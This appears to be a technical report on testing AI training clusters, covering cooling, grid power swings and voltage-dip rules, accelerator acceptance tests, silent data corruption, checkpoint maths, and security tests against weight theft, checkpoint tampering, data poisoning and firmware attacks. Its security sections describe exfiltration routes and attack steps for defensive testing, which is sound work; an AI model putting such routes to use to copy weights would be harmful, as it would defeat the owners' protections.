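The water flow a rack needs is easier to calculate. The heat that water carries away, in kilowatts, equals its flow in kilograms per second, times 4.19, times the number of degrees Celsius it warms. If a rack gives off 100 kilowatts and the water warms by 10 °C, the rack needs 100 / (4.19 × 10), or about 2.4 kilograms of water a second. This is about 2.4 litres a second, since a litre of water weighs about a kilogram.

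Suppose the tester partly closes a valve and the flow halves to 1.2 litres a second. A load bank keeps producing 100 kilowatts, so water that enters at 30 °C should warm by 20 °C instead of 10 °C and leave at 50 °C. An alarm should sound within seconds, and either a standby pump should restore the flow or the control system should cut the load before the coolant passes its limit. If the return temperature stays at 40 °C, a sensor is wrong or the valve did not really close.

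Real servers can produce a more misleading result, because accelerators slow down when they get hot to prevent damage. The water might then leave at only 44 °C, which suggests a milder problem even though the rack has lost almost a third of its power (1.2 × 4.19 × 14 gives about 70 kilowatts) and will delay the whole training job. The tester should therefore record chip speeds as well as temperatures, and count an unexplained slowdown as a failure.

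### Power that rises and falls in unison

A steady load bank also does not reproduce the power swings of training. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80% almost instantly when the accelerators pause to exchange results. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the power draw of large sites can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a job starts, saves a checkpoint or recovers from a fault.

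*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 H100 chips in perfect step would produce a swing of 66.7 megawatts at the grid. Each chip draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle, and losses in the power supply raise the 600-watt difference to 667 watts at the grid. The real swing is probably somewhat smaller, because Ardestani and colleagues found that chips reach their peaks a few milliseconds apart.

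The frequency of swings in power demand matters as well as their size. Measured swings repeat between once a second and once every tens of seconds, and their energy lies mostly between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Part of this range overlaps with the slow natural oscillations in which generators in distant regions swing against each other, so a pulsing load could amplify them. Much of the evidence comes from models, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the lack of real-world data on these fluctuations. Still, scientists at NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI warned of physical damage to grid equipment in a 2025 paper cited in E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

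Meta uses software to fill the pauses in training with unneeded calculations that draw up to about 800 watts per chip. On a cluster that filled a whole site, this completely removed the power pulses from training and slowed the application by less than 3%. EasyRider instead places a new kind of power supply in each rack, so that the load on the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds.

Engineers need the real cluster and a fast meter to test either remedy. The power supplies in Meta's racks report an average over one second, and the monitoring system stores a reading only every few seconds, so a swing that repeats twice a second would not show up in the log. The tester could take 100 readings a second at the grid connection while engineers start a full-size job, save a checkpoint and then kill the job without warning. Killing the job is important because smoothing software might stop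 along with it.

To pass, a building would have to keep its power ramps and swings below set maximums, but no general limit exists yet. Texas RE's *Large Load Development*, from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, mentions a proposal on power variations that is still being prepared. In a rented cluster, the result also depends on the customer. A single software setting turns on Meta's smoothing, so a building that passed with it on could behave quite differently if a tenant leaves it off.

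### Staying connected through a voltage dip

When lightning or a falling branch causes a fault on a power line, the voltage sags over a wide area for a fraction of a second until breakers isolate the line. A data center that switches to its batteries at that moment protects its servers and would pass an ordinary level 5 test. But if many data centers switch at once, it can be a serious problem for the grid, because power stations are suddenly producing far more power than anyone is using.

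*Large Load Risk* (Henry) reports that on 22 July 2026, after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power, taking about 3,000 megawatts of demand off the grid. The frequency spiked across the whole eastern grid and took longer than usual to return to normal. This was not the first such event, as the title of *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) implies. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, had investigated an earlier one from 2024.

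A voltage dip test would probably have exposed the fault if the tester had measured the power drawn from the grid, not just checked the servers. Battery systems may react to one deep dip, or count several shallow ones and then stay on backup, so the test should include both. The level 5 script above includes neither because it cuts the grid supply completely.

Texas already has a rule that could supply the pass marks. The *PUCT Report* (2026) from ERCOT, the state's grid operator, sets out the requirements for what ERCOT calls large computational loads. The state's utility commission approved them in July, and they took effect on 1 August.

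| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Continuously |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

During a deep dip the site may draw less power, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering above 90% of normal. For example, if the voltage at a site drawing 100 megawatts falls to 60% of normal for 0.3 seconds, the site must draw at least 90 megawatts again within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A site that switches to its batteries during the dip has only half a second to return to that level. Battery systems must not disconnect from the grid merely because they have counted too many dips. If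 the equipment cannot operate without such a counter, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

After a failure, the customer has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause and another 90 to submit a plan. ERCOT can disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk. One provision could cause problems for liquid-cooled sites because it allows the cooling to trip when voltage falls below 35% of normal but still requires the computers to recover. The pumps would then have to restart before the coolant got too hot, so a tester should check the cooling and computers together.

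In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected to the speed of the rulemaking process and asked for engineers to work out a solution first. It also proposed a later cut-off for exempting older sites, but ERCOT kept November 2025. Sites already running by then are exempt unless they later make a large enough modification, so much of the existing risk falls outside the rule, although Texas RE says that ERCOT is assessing how existing large loads behave.

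National requirements are less advanced. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that, after an alert in September 2025, NERC found that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data center load it evaluated would behave in a disturbance. NERC issued a stronger alert in May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks transmission line owners to set up commissioning for these loads. Where possible, they should test a site with its computing equipment installed and running, at full load, at no load, and with the voltage 10% above and below normal. Companies that received the alert had to report what they were doing, but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

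These tests improve on load banks, but a 10% change in voltage only reaches the edge of the range in which data centers are expected to operate normally under the Texas rule. It is hard to create a deep voltage dip for a whole campus without disturbing the neighbours. The practical alternative is to test one battery unit with real servers in a laboratory, and use the result to check a computer model of the site. ERCOT (2026) requires a hardware test of this kind. Fault recorders at the grid connection, which NERC also recommends, can later show whether the model was right.

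In July 2026 the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file binding national standards by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) described the draft, which would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC and PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A national standard for behaviour during disturbances will take longer. Henry writes that NERC's working group was still drafting the request for one, and that a draft paper from the group recommends the Texas rule as a baseline.

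### Power usage effectiveness

The best-known measure of a data center's efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, normally over a year. A perfect score is 1. Meta's planning figures of 2.7 megawatts for computing and 0.3 for cooling give a PUE of 3.0 / 2.7, or 1.11, ignoring other losses.

The season affects the result. Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling power briefly exceeded the planned level in summer, so a test in winter would understate how much cooling power the building needs. The ratio also depends on what counts as computing equipment. Meta cools its GB200 racks with separate cooling racks that use about 3% as much power as the servers, and it counts them as computing equipment. Counting them as cooling would raise the ratio to about 1.14.

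PUE also doesn't measure whether the computing was useful. The calculations Meta runs to smooth its power swings count as computing energy, so they can leave PUE unchanged or even improve it while the site uses more electricity for the same training run. The ratio doesn't describe how a site behaves on the grid either. NERC encourages operators who report PUE to also report what kinds of cooling equipment they have, because motors respond to a voltage dip differently from electronics.

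### What a facility certificate covers

Four sets of documents cover the whole building. ISO/IEC 22237 is an international series on the design and operation of data centers. TIA-942 is an American standard for their architecture, and TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* describes the current version, TIA-942-C. The Uptime Institute, a private company, grades sites in four tiers. The newest is the 2026 AI Data Center Energy Performance Framework by ASHRAE, NEMA (the electrical manufacturers' association) and PNNL (a US research laboratory). EC&M's *Collaborative Standards for Sustainable and Efficient AI Data Center Operations* describes it as best-practice guidance that its creators will keep updating.

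| Document | What it covers | What a certificate can apply to |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22237 | Construction, power, cooling, cabling, security and operation, with four classes of availability | A design or a building, depending on the outside certifier, since ISO issues no certificates |
| TIA-942-C | Power, cooling, telecommunications, fire protection, physical security, safety and monitoring | A design or a finished site, with separate certificates |
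| Uptime Institute tiers | Capacity, backup equipment, maintenance and tolerance of faults in power and cooling | Design documents, the constructed facility or its operation, with separate certificates |
| ASHRAE, NEMA and PNNL framework | Energy performance, from design and grid connection to commissioning and operation | Nothing, because it is guidance |

A customer should ask which certificate a landlord holds. A Tier III design lets staff take any part of the power or cooling system out of service without stopping the servers, and a Tier IV design also survives the unexpected failure of any single part. If the certificate covers only the design documents, it doesn't show that the builder followed them. To certify the constructed facility, Uptime's engineers watch demonstrations on site, much like those in a level 5 test.

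Even that certificate shows only how well a building keeps its servers running when something fails. The tiers allow a building to leave the grid at the first sign of trouble, so one with the highest grade, Tier IV, could have joined the transfer of 22 July without breaking any requirement. A developer who leases space for AI training should also ask for the voltage dip results and a recording of the power swings, and should repeat the flow test after installing its own racks.

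## Testing accelerators and clusters for faults

Once the building can power and cool the racks, a buyer or tenant runs acceptance tests to check that the cluster works before agreeing to take it. The tests start with single servers and end with a large training job, because a fault is much easier to trace in one machine than in thousands that wait for each other.

### From the inventory to a trial training job

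Chip makers publish many of the procedures. AMD, which competes with NVIDIA in accelerators, also gives pass marks for servers that hold eight of its MI355X chips:

| Step | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Read out the chips, links, memory and firmware of each server | Eight accelerators, each with a full-speed link on 16 lanes; at least 3 terabytes of system memory; the same firmware on all servers |
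| Stress runs | Two hours of broad tests, one hour of computing, three hours of linear algebra | No failures |
| Memory and links | Eight hours of memory tests in four rounds, ten minutes on the links to the host | No memory errors, stable links at the expected speed |
| Communication | Exchange data within a server, then among up to 128 servers for ten hours | At least 304 gigabytes per second within a server, "expected bandwidth" across the network |
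| Trial job | Train the language model Llama 3.1 405B for 24 hours | The job completes without failures |

The inventory should rely on data read electronically from the chips, because labels can be false. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed export inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. The next step of a full acceptance test would expose such a replica, because the replica cannot run anything.

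In a stress run, each accelerator multiplies large matrices at full power while software checks the results and records errors and temperatures. NVIDIA's *Diagnostics* describes tests for particular weaknesses. One changes the power demand rapidly to expose an unstable supply, and another looks for memory cells stuck at one value. A chip that cannot sustain the requested speed may be defective or just badly cooled.

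A report that a server "passed diagnostics" means little unless it includes how long the tests ran. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* lists four levels of testing, which take from under 2.5 seconds to up to 2.25 hours on a server with eight GPUs. AMD's criteria for the MI355X require two hours of a broad test, while its general acceptance guide estimates six hours for a test of the same name.

The communication tests imitate what accelerators do at the end of a training step. In an operation called all-reduce, every accelerator contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. With eight accelerators and 8 gigabytes of numbers, each accelerator sends 2 × 7/8 × 8 = 14 gigabytes under the usual method. Sending that much takes about 0.05 seconds at AMD's pass mark of 304 gigabytes per second.

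The tester then repeats the operation with more and more servers. RDP, a server vendor, says bandwidth between servers should stay almost constant from two servers to the full cluster. If it drops when the test first crosses a particular layer of switches, the fault is probably in that layer. A single bad server can also spoil the measurement for all the others, so the procedure in AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* excludes from the network tests any server that failed the hardware tests.

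The trial job puts the chips, network and storage under load at the same time, and includes writing checkpoints. AMD's minimum times for the whole sequence add up to a little over two days, excluding setup and reruns of failed tests.

### Repeat tests in service

A cluster can develop faults within months of passing its tests. NVIDIA recommends a quick test before a server accepts a job, a medium one after a job has failed, and a long one before a repaired server returns to service. The longer tests need idle machines, so they reduce the time available for jobs. Monitoring during normal work takes up less computing time, but a server can run for weeks without an alarm and still fail an active test.

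Microsoft tests servers in its Azure cloud before they cause incidents. *SuperBench* (Xiong, 2024) reports that the company's system had validated hundreds of thousands of GPUs in two years. The journal version (*SuperBench*, 2026) reports that the system can make the average time between incidents up to 22.61 times longer. That is the best result from a testbed and simulations, so customers should not expect it in ordinary service.

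Slow parts are harder to locate than failed ones because every accelerator in the job slows down with them. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Meta finds the slow GPU by comparing how long each one spends in the exchange of results. The GPU with the shortest time is usually the slow one, because it arrives last and the others have been waiting for it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Meta's diagnostic tool on about 1,500 deliberately caused complete stoppages. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest down to a few candidates.

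### Chips that compute wrong results without an error

In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong result and the job continues without an error. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centers had defects that factory tests had missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 per million silently corrupted data. At these rates, the rented cluster of 20,000 accelerators would have about 100 defective chips over its lifetime, about 20 of which would silently corrupt data.

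Some defective chips pass factory tests because manufacturers have only minutes to test each chip, and a defect may show up only at a certain voltage, clock speed and temperature. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that AI training pushes hardware hard enough to activate defects that factory stress tests would probably miss. Other chips are fine when they leave the factory and deteriorate later. When Google sent a selection of defective chips back to the manufacturers, 29% failed tests that they had previously passed. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in another 36%.

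Longer acceptance tests would be of limited help. Mitra and colleagues inserted checks into real training jobs on accelerators already known to be defective and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. That is much higher than the rate of errors caused by radiation, but if the errors came at random, a 24-hour test would catch such a chip only about 2% of the time. Real errors depend on the load and often come in bursts, so this figure is only a rough guide.

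For one type of server at Google, a few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines that the company eventually identified. Tests on machines in service found 29%, and checks built into users' software found 10%. Investigations of crashes and other suspicious events found the remaining 49%. An operator that tests only before deployment would therefore miss most of the defective machines.

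An operator screening for silent corruption needs to know the right answer in advance. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud company that trains a small language model on each server and compares the outputs with stored correct values. Meta runs the same short training job repeatedly and looks for servers whose checkpoints differ. Two runs normally differ slightly even on healthy chips, because rounding depends on the order of the additions, so Meta switches off some of the optimisations that make training fast. The test then runs different code from the real job and could miss a defect that only the faster code triggers.

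### What corrupted results do to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed the cloud company's screening and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model, with software that made every calculation repeatable, so any difference between their results came from a fault. To see where the errors arose, the researchers replaced the faulty server's results with the correct ones after each part of the calculation.

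Three of the 15 servers produced no errors in this experiment, although all 15 had failed the screening. On the worst server, almost 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. On the least affected of the 12 servers that produced errors, fewer than one in a trillion were wrong. Some values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the total error in a single correction to the weights never exceeded 5.1% of the correction's size.

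When the researchers trained models from scratch on faulty servers, the loss (the measure of error that engineers watch during training) stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy server. A normal loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the hardware is sound. Models fine-tuned on faulty servers mostly performed about as well as those from healthy ones, but the loss jumped on some servers, and in a few cases the errors ruined the weights.

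Other researchers inject artificial faults, which lets them control where an error occurs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) did this with models of up to 1.3 billion weights and found that repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update could largely repair the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protected the most vulnerable calculations, which lengthened the run time by 1.65% to 6.76%. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading ones, so the benefit and the added run time on a large cluster remain uncertain.

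The choice of artificial fault also matters. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA data center GPU. Fewer than 40% of the events in which bits changed affected just one bit, so a test that flips only one bit at a time is unrealistic. Only 1.01% of the resulting silent errors were infinite or undefined numbers, so software that raises an alarm only for such numbers would miss almost all the errors.

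Silent corruption occurs in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite reports from 2024 in which Meta blamed it for six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. In Meta's newer job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of 678 interruptions to numerical errors, a category that includes silent corruption. All 37 came from seven servers, but finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly became enormous. These counts include only detected errors.

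### Why large clusters fail so often

A large cluster fails often even if its parts are reliable. If each part fails once every M hours on average, a job that stops whenever any of N parts fails will stop every M/N hours on average. MCCL cites an example in which each network link lasts five years, or 43,800 hours, on average. With 100,000 links, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes.

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, or one every 3.1 hours, according to its 2024 report. Each chip, together with its share of the servers and network, caused an interruption only once every 5.8 years on average.

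The operator has to weigh the work lost since the last checkpoint against the pauses for saving. Suppose that writing a checkpoint takes C minutes, the job saves after every T minutes of work, and failures come every M minutes on average. The share of time lost is then about

C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent writing. The second is the repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's formula:

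T = √(2CM)

If a failure occurs every 3.1 hours (186 minutes) and a checkpoint takes two minutes to write, the checkpoint interval T is √(2 × 2 × 186), or about 27 minutes. Writing checkpoints takes 2/27 of the time, about 7%, and repeating lost work takes another 7%, so the cluster loses roughly 15% of its time. If each restart takes ten minutes, that adds 10/186, or about 5%.

Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3, so its checkpoints and restarts must have been much quicker than in this example. If a checkpoint stops the job for only ten seconds, the best interval under the formula is eight minutes, and the share of time lost falls to about 4%. Saving more often also produces more copies of the model, all of which need protection from theft.

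Reliability per chip seems to have improved since then. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in the job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours on a cluster twice the size of Llama 3's, so the rate per chip fell by about 40%. The main causes also changed. Faulty GPU computing used to be the most common cause but now accounts for 7.4% of interruptions, while GPU memory accounts for 22.9%. The job still trained effectively 95% to 97% of the time.

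At 100,000 GPUs, the same rate would mean a failure every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put it at every 18 minutes. Extra network layers between buildings or a different way of counting could explain the difference. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a much smaller cluster, cites an estimate of about 30 minutes for this size. At any of these rates, restarting becomes the main problem. Meta needed up to ten minutes to restart a job of this size, which can leave only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Meta's new method divides the cluster into groups that each train on part of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues measured a stall of three minutes and calculate that the method raises effective training time to 80%.

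These failure rates also affect the pass mark for the trial job. At one failure every 30 minutes per 100,000 GPUs, AMD's largest trial, with 1,024 accelerators, would have a failure about every 49 hours, and a typical cluster of that size would run for 24 hours without one about 61% of the time. The rented cluster of 20,000 accelerators would have nearly ten failures a day, so a job that uses all of them for a day would almost never meet the requirement "completes without failures".

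A better criterion for the full cluster would limit the number of interruptions and the time to recover from each. As an illustration, the buyer could allow up to 15 interruptions in 24 hours and require a restart within ten minutes of each. If failures are independent, a cluster with the typical failure rate would stay within 15 interruptions about 96% of the time, and one with twice that rate would do so only about 20% of the time.

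### Errors on 1,056 GPUs in Illinois

Most of the figures above come from companies that study their own clusters. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from Delta, a public research system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States. The logs cover 448 A100 GPUs over 895 days and 608 newer H100 GPUs over 146 days.

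| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors in the logs | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Time between errors, whole system | 1.4 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Time between errors, per server | 154 hours | 292 hours |
| Time between uncorrectable memory errors, per GPU | 283,271 hours | 88,768 hours |
| Availability per server | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The error counts overstate how often the hardware broke. Of the H100 errors, 95% occurred in the unit that manages access to memory, and a bug in a user's program can also cause these. Memory errors that the chip could not correct were much rarer, but they occurred 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100, partly because the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory. This comparison is based on only 24 errors on the H100s and 34 on the A100s. The H100s did better in other respects. The links between them had no recorded errors, while those between the A100s had 1,922.

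An availability of 99.3% means about ten minutes of downtime per server per day, which matters for a large job because it needs all its servers at once. Cui and colleagues simulated larger systems and found that an operator would need about 5% more servers to keep jobs available 99.9% of the time. For the rented cluster, this would mean 1,000 spare accelerators. The estimate may not apply exactly, because Delta's GPUs were busy only about half the time and most of its jobs used only one. A buyer should still ask how many spares the provider keeps and whether they have passed the same tests.

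### Peak speed, benchmark speed and useful output

Unlike fault tests, which check whether a cluster works, benchmarks measure how fast it is. The best-known AI benchmark suite is MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, and its inference benchmark measures how quickly a system can answer requests. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies usually run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review. They have an incentive to tune those systems carefully, so a customer's cluster may be slower.

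In 2025, NVIDIA launched Exemplar Clouds, a scheme that labels cloud providers for high performance and resilience. Providers run public test jobs for training, fine-tuning and inference, which customers can repeat on rented machines. But NVIDIA sells the chips, decides who gets the label and helps its partners earn it, and the launch announcement gives no numerical pass mark.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do per second if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Benchmark speed is lower because the chip also waits for memory and for other chips. Over a long run, useful output is lower still, because of failures, checkpoints and repeated work.

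Suppose a chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and a well-tuned benchmark achieves 45% of it, or 450 trillion. If the cluster then loses 15% of its time, as in the checkpoint example, the chip's useful output averages about 380 trillion. A benchmark that finishes within an hour would hardly show the lost time, so a buyer comparing clouds should ask for results over several weeks, including all interruptions. The share of peak speed that a job achieves also affects estimates of how much computing a model took to train.

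### Which pass marks are public

AMD's criteria are unusually specific, but they become vaguer as the tests get larger. The limit of 304 gigabytes per second applies within one server. Across the network, the guide specifies only "expected bandwidth", and buyers have to contact AMD for the training recipes for their use. NVIDIA publishes its test methods, and its software includes default thresholds for each product. Whoever runs the test can change these thresholds, so a test report should include the settings. NVIDIA also warns that its diagnostics do not determine whether a customer can return a faulty chip under warranty. AWS's *GPU Stress Testing* gives customers of Amazon's cloud a procedure that combines NVIDIA's diagnostics with a separate stress tool.

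Buyers usually negotiate the numerical requirements that a whole cluster must meet. RDP advises them to make the company that assembles the cluster commit to a bandwidth for the exact number of GPUs and message size, with an agreed tolerance of 5% to 10%. Buyers also need to negotiate how many interruptions they will accept, how quickly the provider must replace a server, and who pays for lost time. These terms normally stay in private contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether two clusters that "passed acceptance" met similar requirements.

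## Testing security against theft and tampering

A cluster can pass its acceptance tests and train for weeks without interruption while somebody copies the model. Security testers therefore have to imitate the steps of an attack and record how the defences respond. An attacker may want to steal the weights or a checkpoint, or to alter the training run, and may begin either attack by taking over the machines.

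### How fast the weights could leave

To test how well a model's weights are protected, the tester fills a dummy file of the same size with random numbers and tries to copy it to a machine outside the security boundary. Random numbers don't compress, so the tester knows how much data has to cross the boundary. If the file arrives, the tester has found a way to steal the model. If it doesn't, the result covers only the methods the tester tried.

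Nobody can test every method of theft, so the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data serves as the last defence. One terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) can be copied out in 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second. The units are easy to confuse because network engineers usually count in bits and storage engineers in bytes. A limit of one megabit per second, as in the earlier example, is eight times as strict as one megabyte per second.

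The SL5 draft does not specify the limit. An organisation could calculate it from the time it needs to notice and stop an intruder. If that is 60 days, copying a one-terabyte file of model weights must take at least 5.2 million seconds, which allows 193 kilobytes per second. A thief might also accept a less exact copy. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would cut the file to a quarter of its size, so the limit would have to fall to 48 kilobytes per second. That is still enough for ordinary text. A language model produces text in pieces of roughly four bytes, so the limit would allow about 12,000 pieces per second, or 50 per second for each of 240 users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers cross the boundary.

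The limit has to hold for all routes together. With a limit of one megabyte per second, a tester could confirm this as follows (the procedure is illustrative):

1. Compare the network drawings with the cables that actually cross the boundary. Include backup links, the management network, exported logs, suppliers' remote support, and the controls for power and cooling.
2. Send random data through each route as fast as possible for 24 hours, and count what arrives outside. No more than 86.4 gigabytes may arrive. A shorter test could give a misleading result, because some devices allow brief bursts above their limit.
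3. Repeat the test on all routes at once. The total must still be no more than 86.4 gigabytes.
4. Restart the limiting device, cut its power and switch to its backup. The data must stop or stay within the limit.
5. Try to raise the limit from an administrator's account. This must fail without physical access to the device.

Suppose the main gateway passes, but the logs leave through an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second link. A thief could send the whole terabyte out through that link in a little over two hours. A thief could also copy the model out in 28 hours by using ten separate routes that each obey the limit.

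Some thefts remain possible even if every route passes its test. An encryption key is typically only 32 bytes long, so the limit won't stop an attacker from sending out the key to an encrypted copy of the model that is already outside the boundary. Guo and Tomlinson also describe distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many ordinary queries and trains an imitation on the answers. Someone could also carry data out by hand, since a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers leave on encrypted drives, so the tester should match every drive that left against its approval, then try to carry out an unapproved one.

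### Why traffic inside the cluster is hard to inspect

Catching the thief before the data reaches the boundary would be better, but accelerator networks lack the inspection points of an office network, and adding them would be difficult. The rented cluster of 20,000 accelerators has one 400-gigabit-per-second link per accelerator, for a combined capacity of 1,000 terabytes per second. A full copy of a one-terabyte model would equal a thousandth of a second of traffic at that capacity. The traffic also comes in short bursts, and any delay an inspection device adds to one link can hold up the whole training job.

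Security software on the servers can monitor little of this traffic, because accelerators exchange data by remote direct memory access, which writes straight into another machine's memory and largely bypasses its operating system. Inspecting the contents would not help much either, because normal training traffic already consists of weights and corrections to them. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption between accelerators, which protects against cable tapping but also makes the data unreadable to an inspection device.

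A tester can check whether the operator notices unusual connections. Switches record how much data each machine sends and where, and training repeats a similar pattern at every step. The tester could copy a dummy file from a training server to a machine that isn't part of the job, and require an alarm within a minute. An attacker who copies slowly to a machine that is already part of the job would probably escape notice. The strictest tests therefore belong where data leaves the fast network for storage, management or the outside world.

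### Checkpoints and the training run

A job that saves every 27 minutes, as in the earlier example, writes 4,800 checkpoints in 90 days. Operators normally delete most of them. The tester checks the log of saved checkpoints against the files that still exist, including backups, and tries to recover a deleted checkpoint. Reading a stored file directly from a drive should produce only encrypted data. These tests give good evidence about copies in the storage system, but they can't detect a copy that someone has already moved elsewhere.

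To test for tampering, the tester changes one bit in a spare checkpoint and tries to restart the job from it. The job should reject the file, raise an alarm and resume from an intact checkpoint. ETSI's TS 104 033, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), requires platforms to resume training after a fault or attack, but only recommends that they check the integrity of models and datasets before use. A platform could apparently restart from the altered file and still conform. Even a valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since it was signed, so it would not reveal that an attacker had altered the weights in memory before the save.

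Sabotage can also enter a training run through its data or its software. To test the data screening, the tester hides known malicious samples in an incoming delivery and counts how many the screening stops. A high score is weak evidence that the screening would stop new kinds of attack. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want organisations to record which version of the detection software screened each item, so that they can screen it again when better software becomes available. To check that these records exist, a tester can pick 100 items from the training data and ask to see the record for each.

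Guo and Tomlinson describe a December 2022 software attack that targeted PyTorch, a widely used AI library, with a malicious package called torchtriton. A tester can submit a harmless package without an approved signature to the cluster and check that it never runs.

A more direct test of the run is to repeat part of it. The tester picks two neighbouring checkpoints, reruns the training between them on other servers with the recorded data and code, and compares the resulting weights. If they match to within normal rounding differences, it is unlikely that anyone altered that stretch. The tester shouldn't tell the operator which stretches will be rerun until the original run is over. If only one of the 4,800 stretches was altered, rerunning 48 of them has only a 1% chance of including it. A rerun also reproduces the effect of any poisoned data, so it can't replace the screening.

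### Firmware and the management network

Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in the servers' controllers, including leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces and ways for an attacker to move from the controller to the server. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", a label for systems that control everything else.

The connection test in the scoping example started from customers' servers. A second test should start from a controller, because an intruder who has taken over one will try to reach the others. In the rented cluster, the tester could try to connect from one controller in each of the 278 racks to each of the other 4,999 controllers. These roughly 1.4 million attempts would take about 23 minutes at 1,000 per second. Only connections on a written list should succeed. The tester should also cancel an administrator's account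 and measure how long its open sessions keep working.

The scoping example checked that accelerators reject altered firmware. They should also reject old versions with known flaws, which still carry the manufacturer's valid signature. When customers rent whole servers, one customer could leave malicious code in the start-up firmware for the next, because such code can survive a new operating system and even a new hard drive. To test for this, the tester rents a server, tries to leave a harmless mark in the firmware, returns the server and looks for the mark when the server is next available. ETSI requires manufacturers to disable external debugging ports, so a tester can connect to the ports on a few machines and confirm that they do not respond.

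All these checks can be fooled if the tester relies on the firmware to report its own version, because malicious firmware can report the expected one. The tester can read the memory chip directly with separate equipment, but this is slow and usually requires opening the server, so for a whole cluster the evidence has to come from a part of the chip that the firmware can't change.

### Attestation, from the hardware key to the verifier's decision

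Attestation provides that evidence. Details differ between manufacturers, but a typical process works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The server that will contain the chip cannot read the secret key.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it calculates a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware and checks the manufacturer's signature. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next. Refusing to start software without a valid signature is called secure boot, and recording the fingerprints is called measured boot.
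3. The verifier, for example a computer that belongs to the developer, sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with its secret key, or with another key derived from it.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved firmware.
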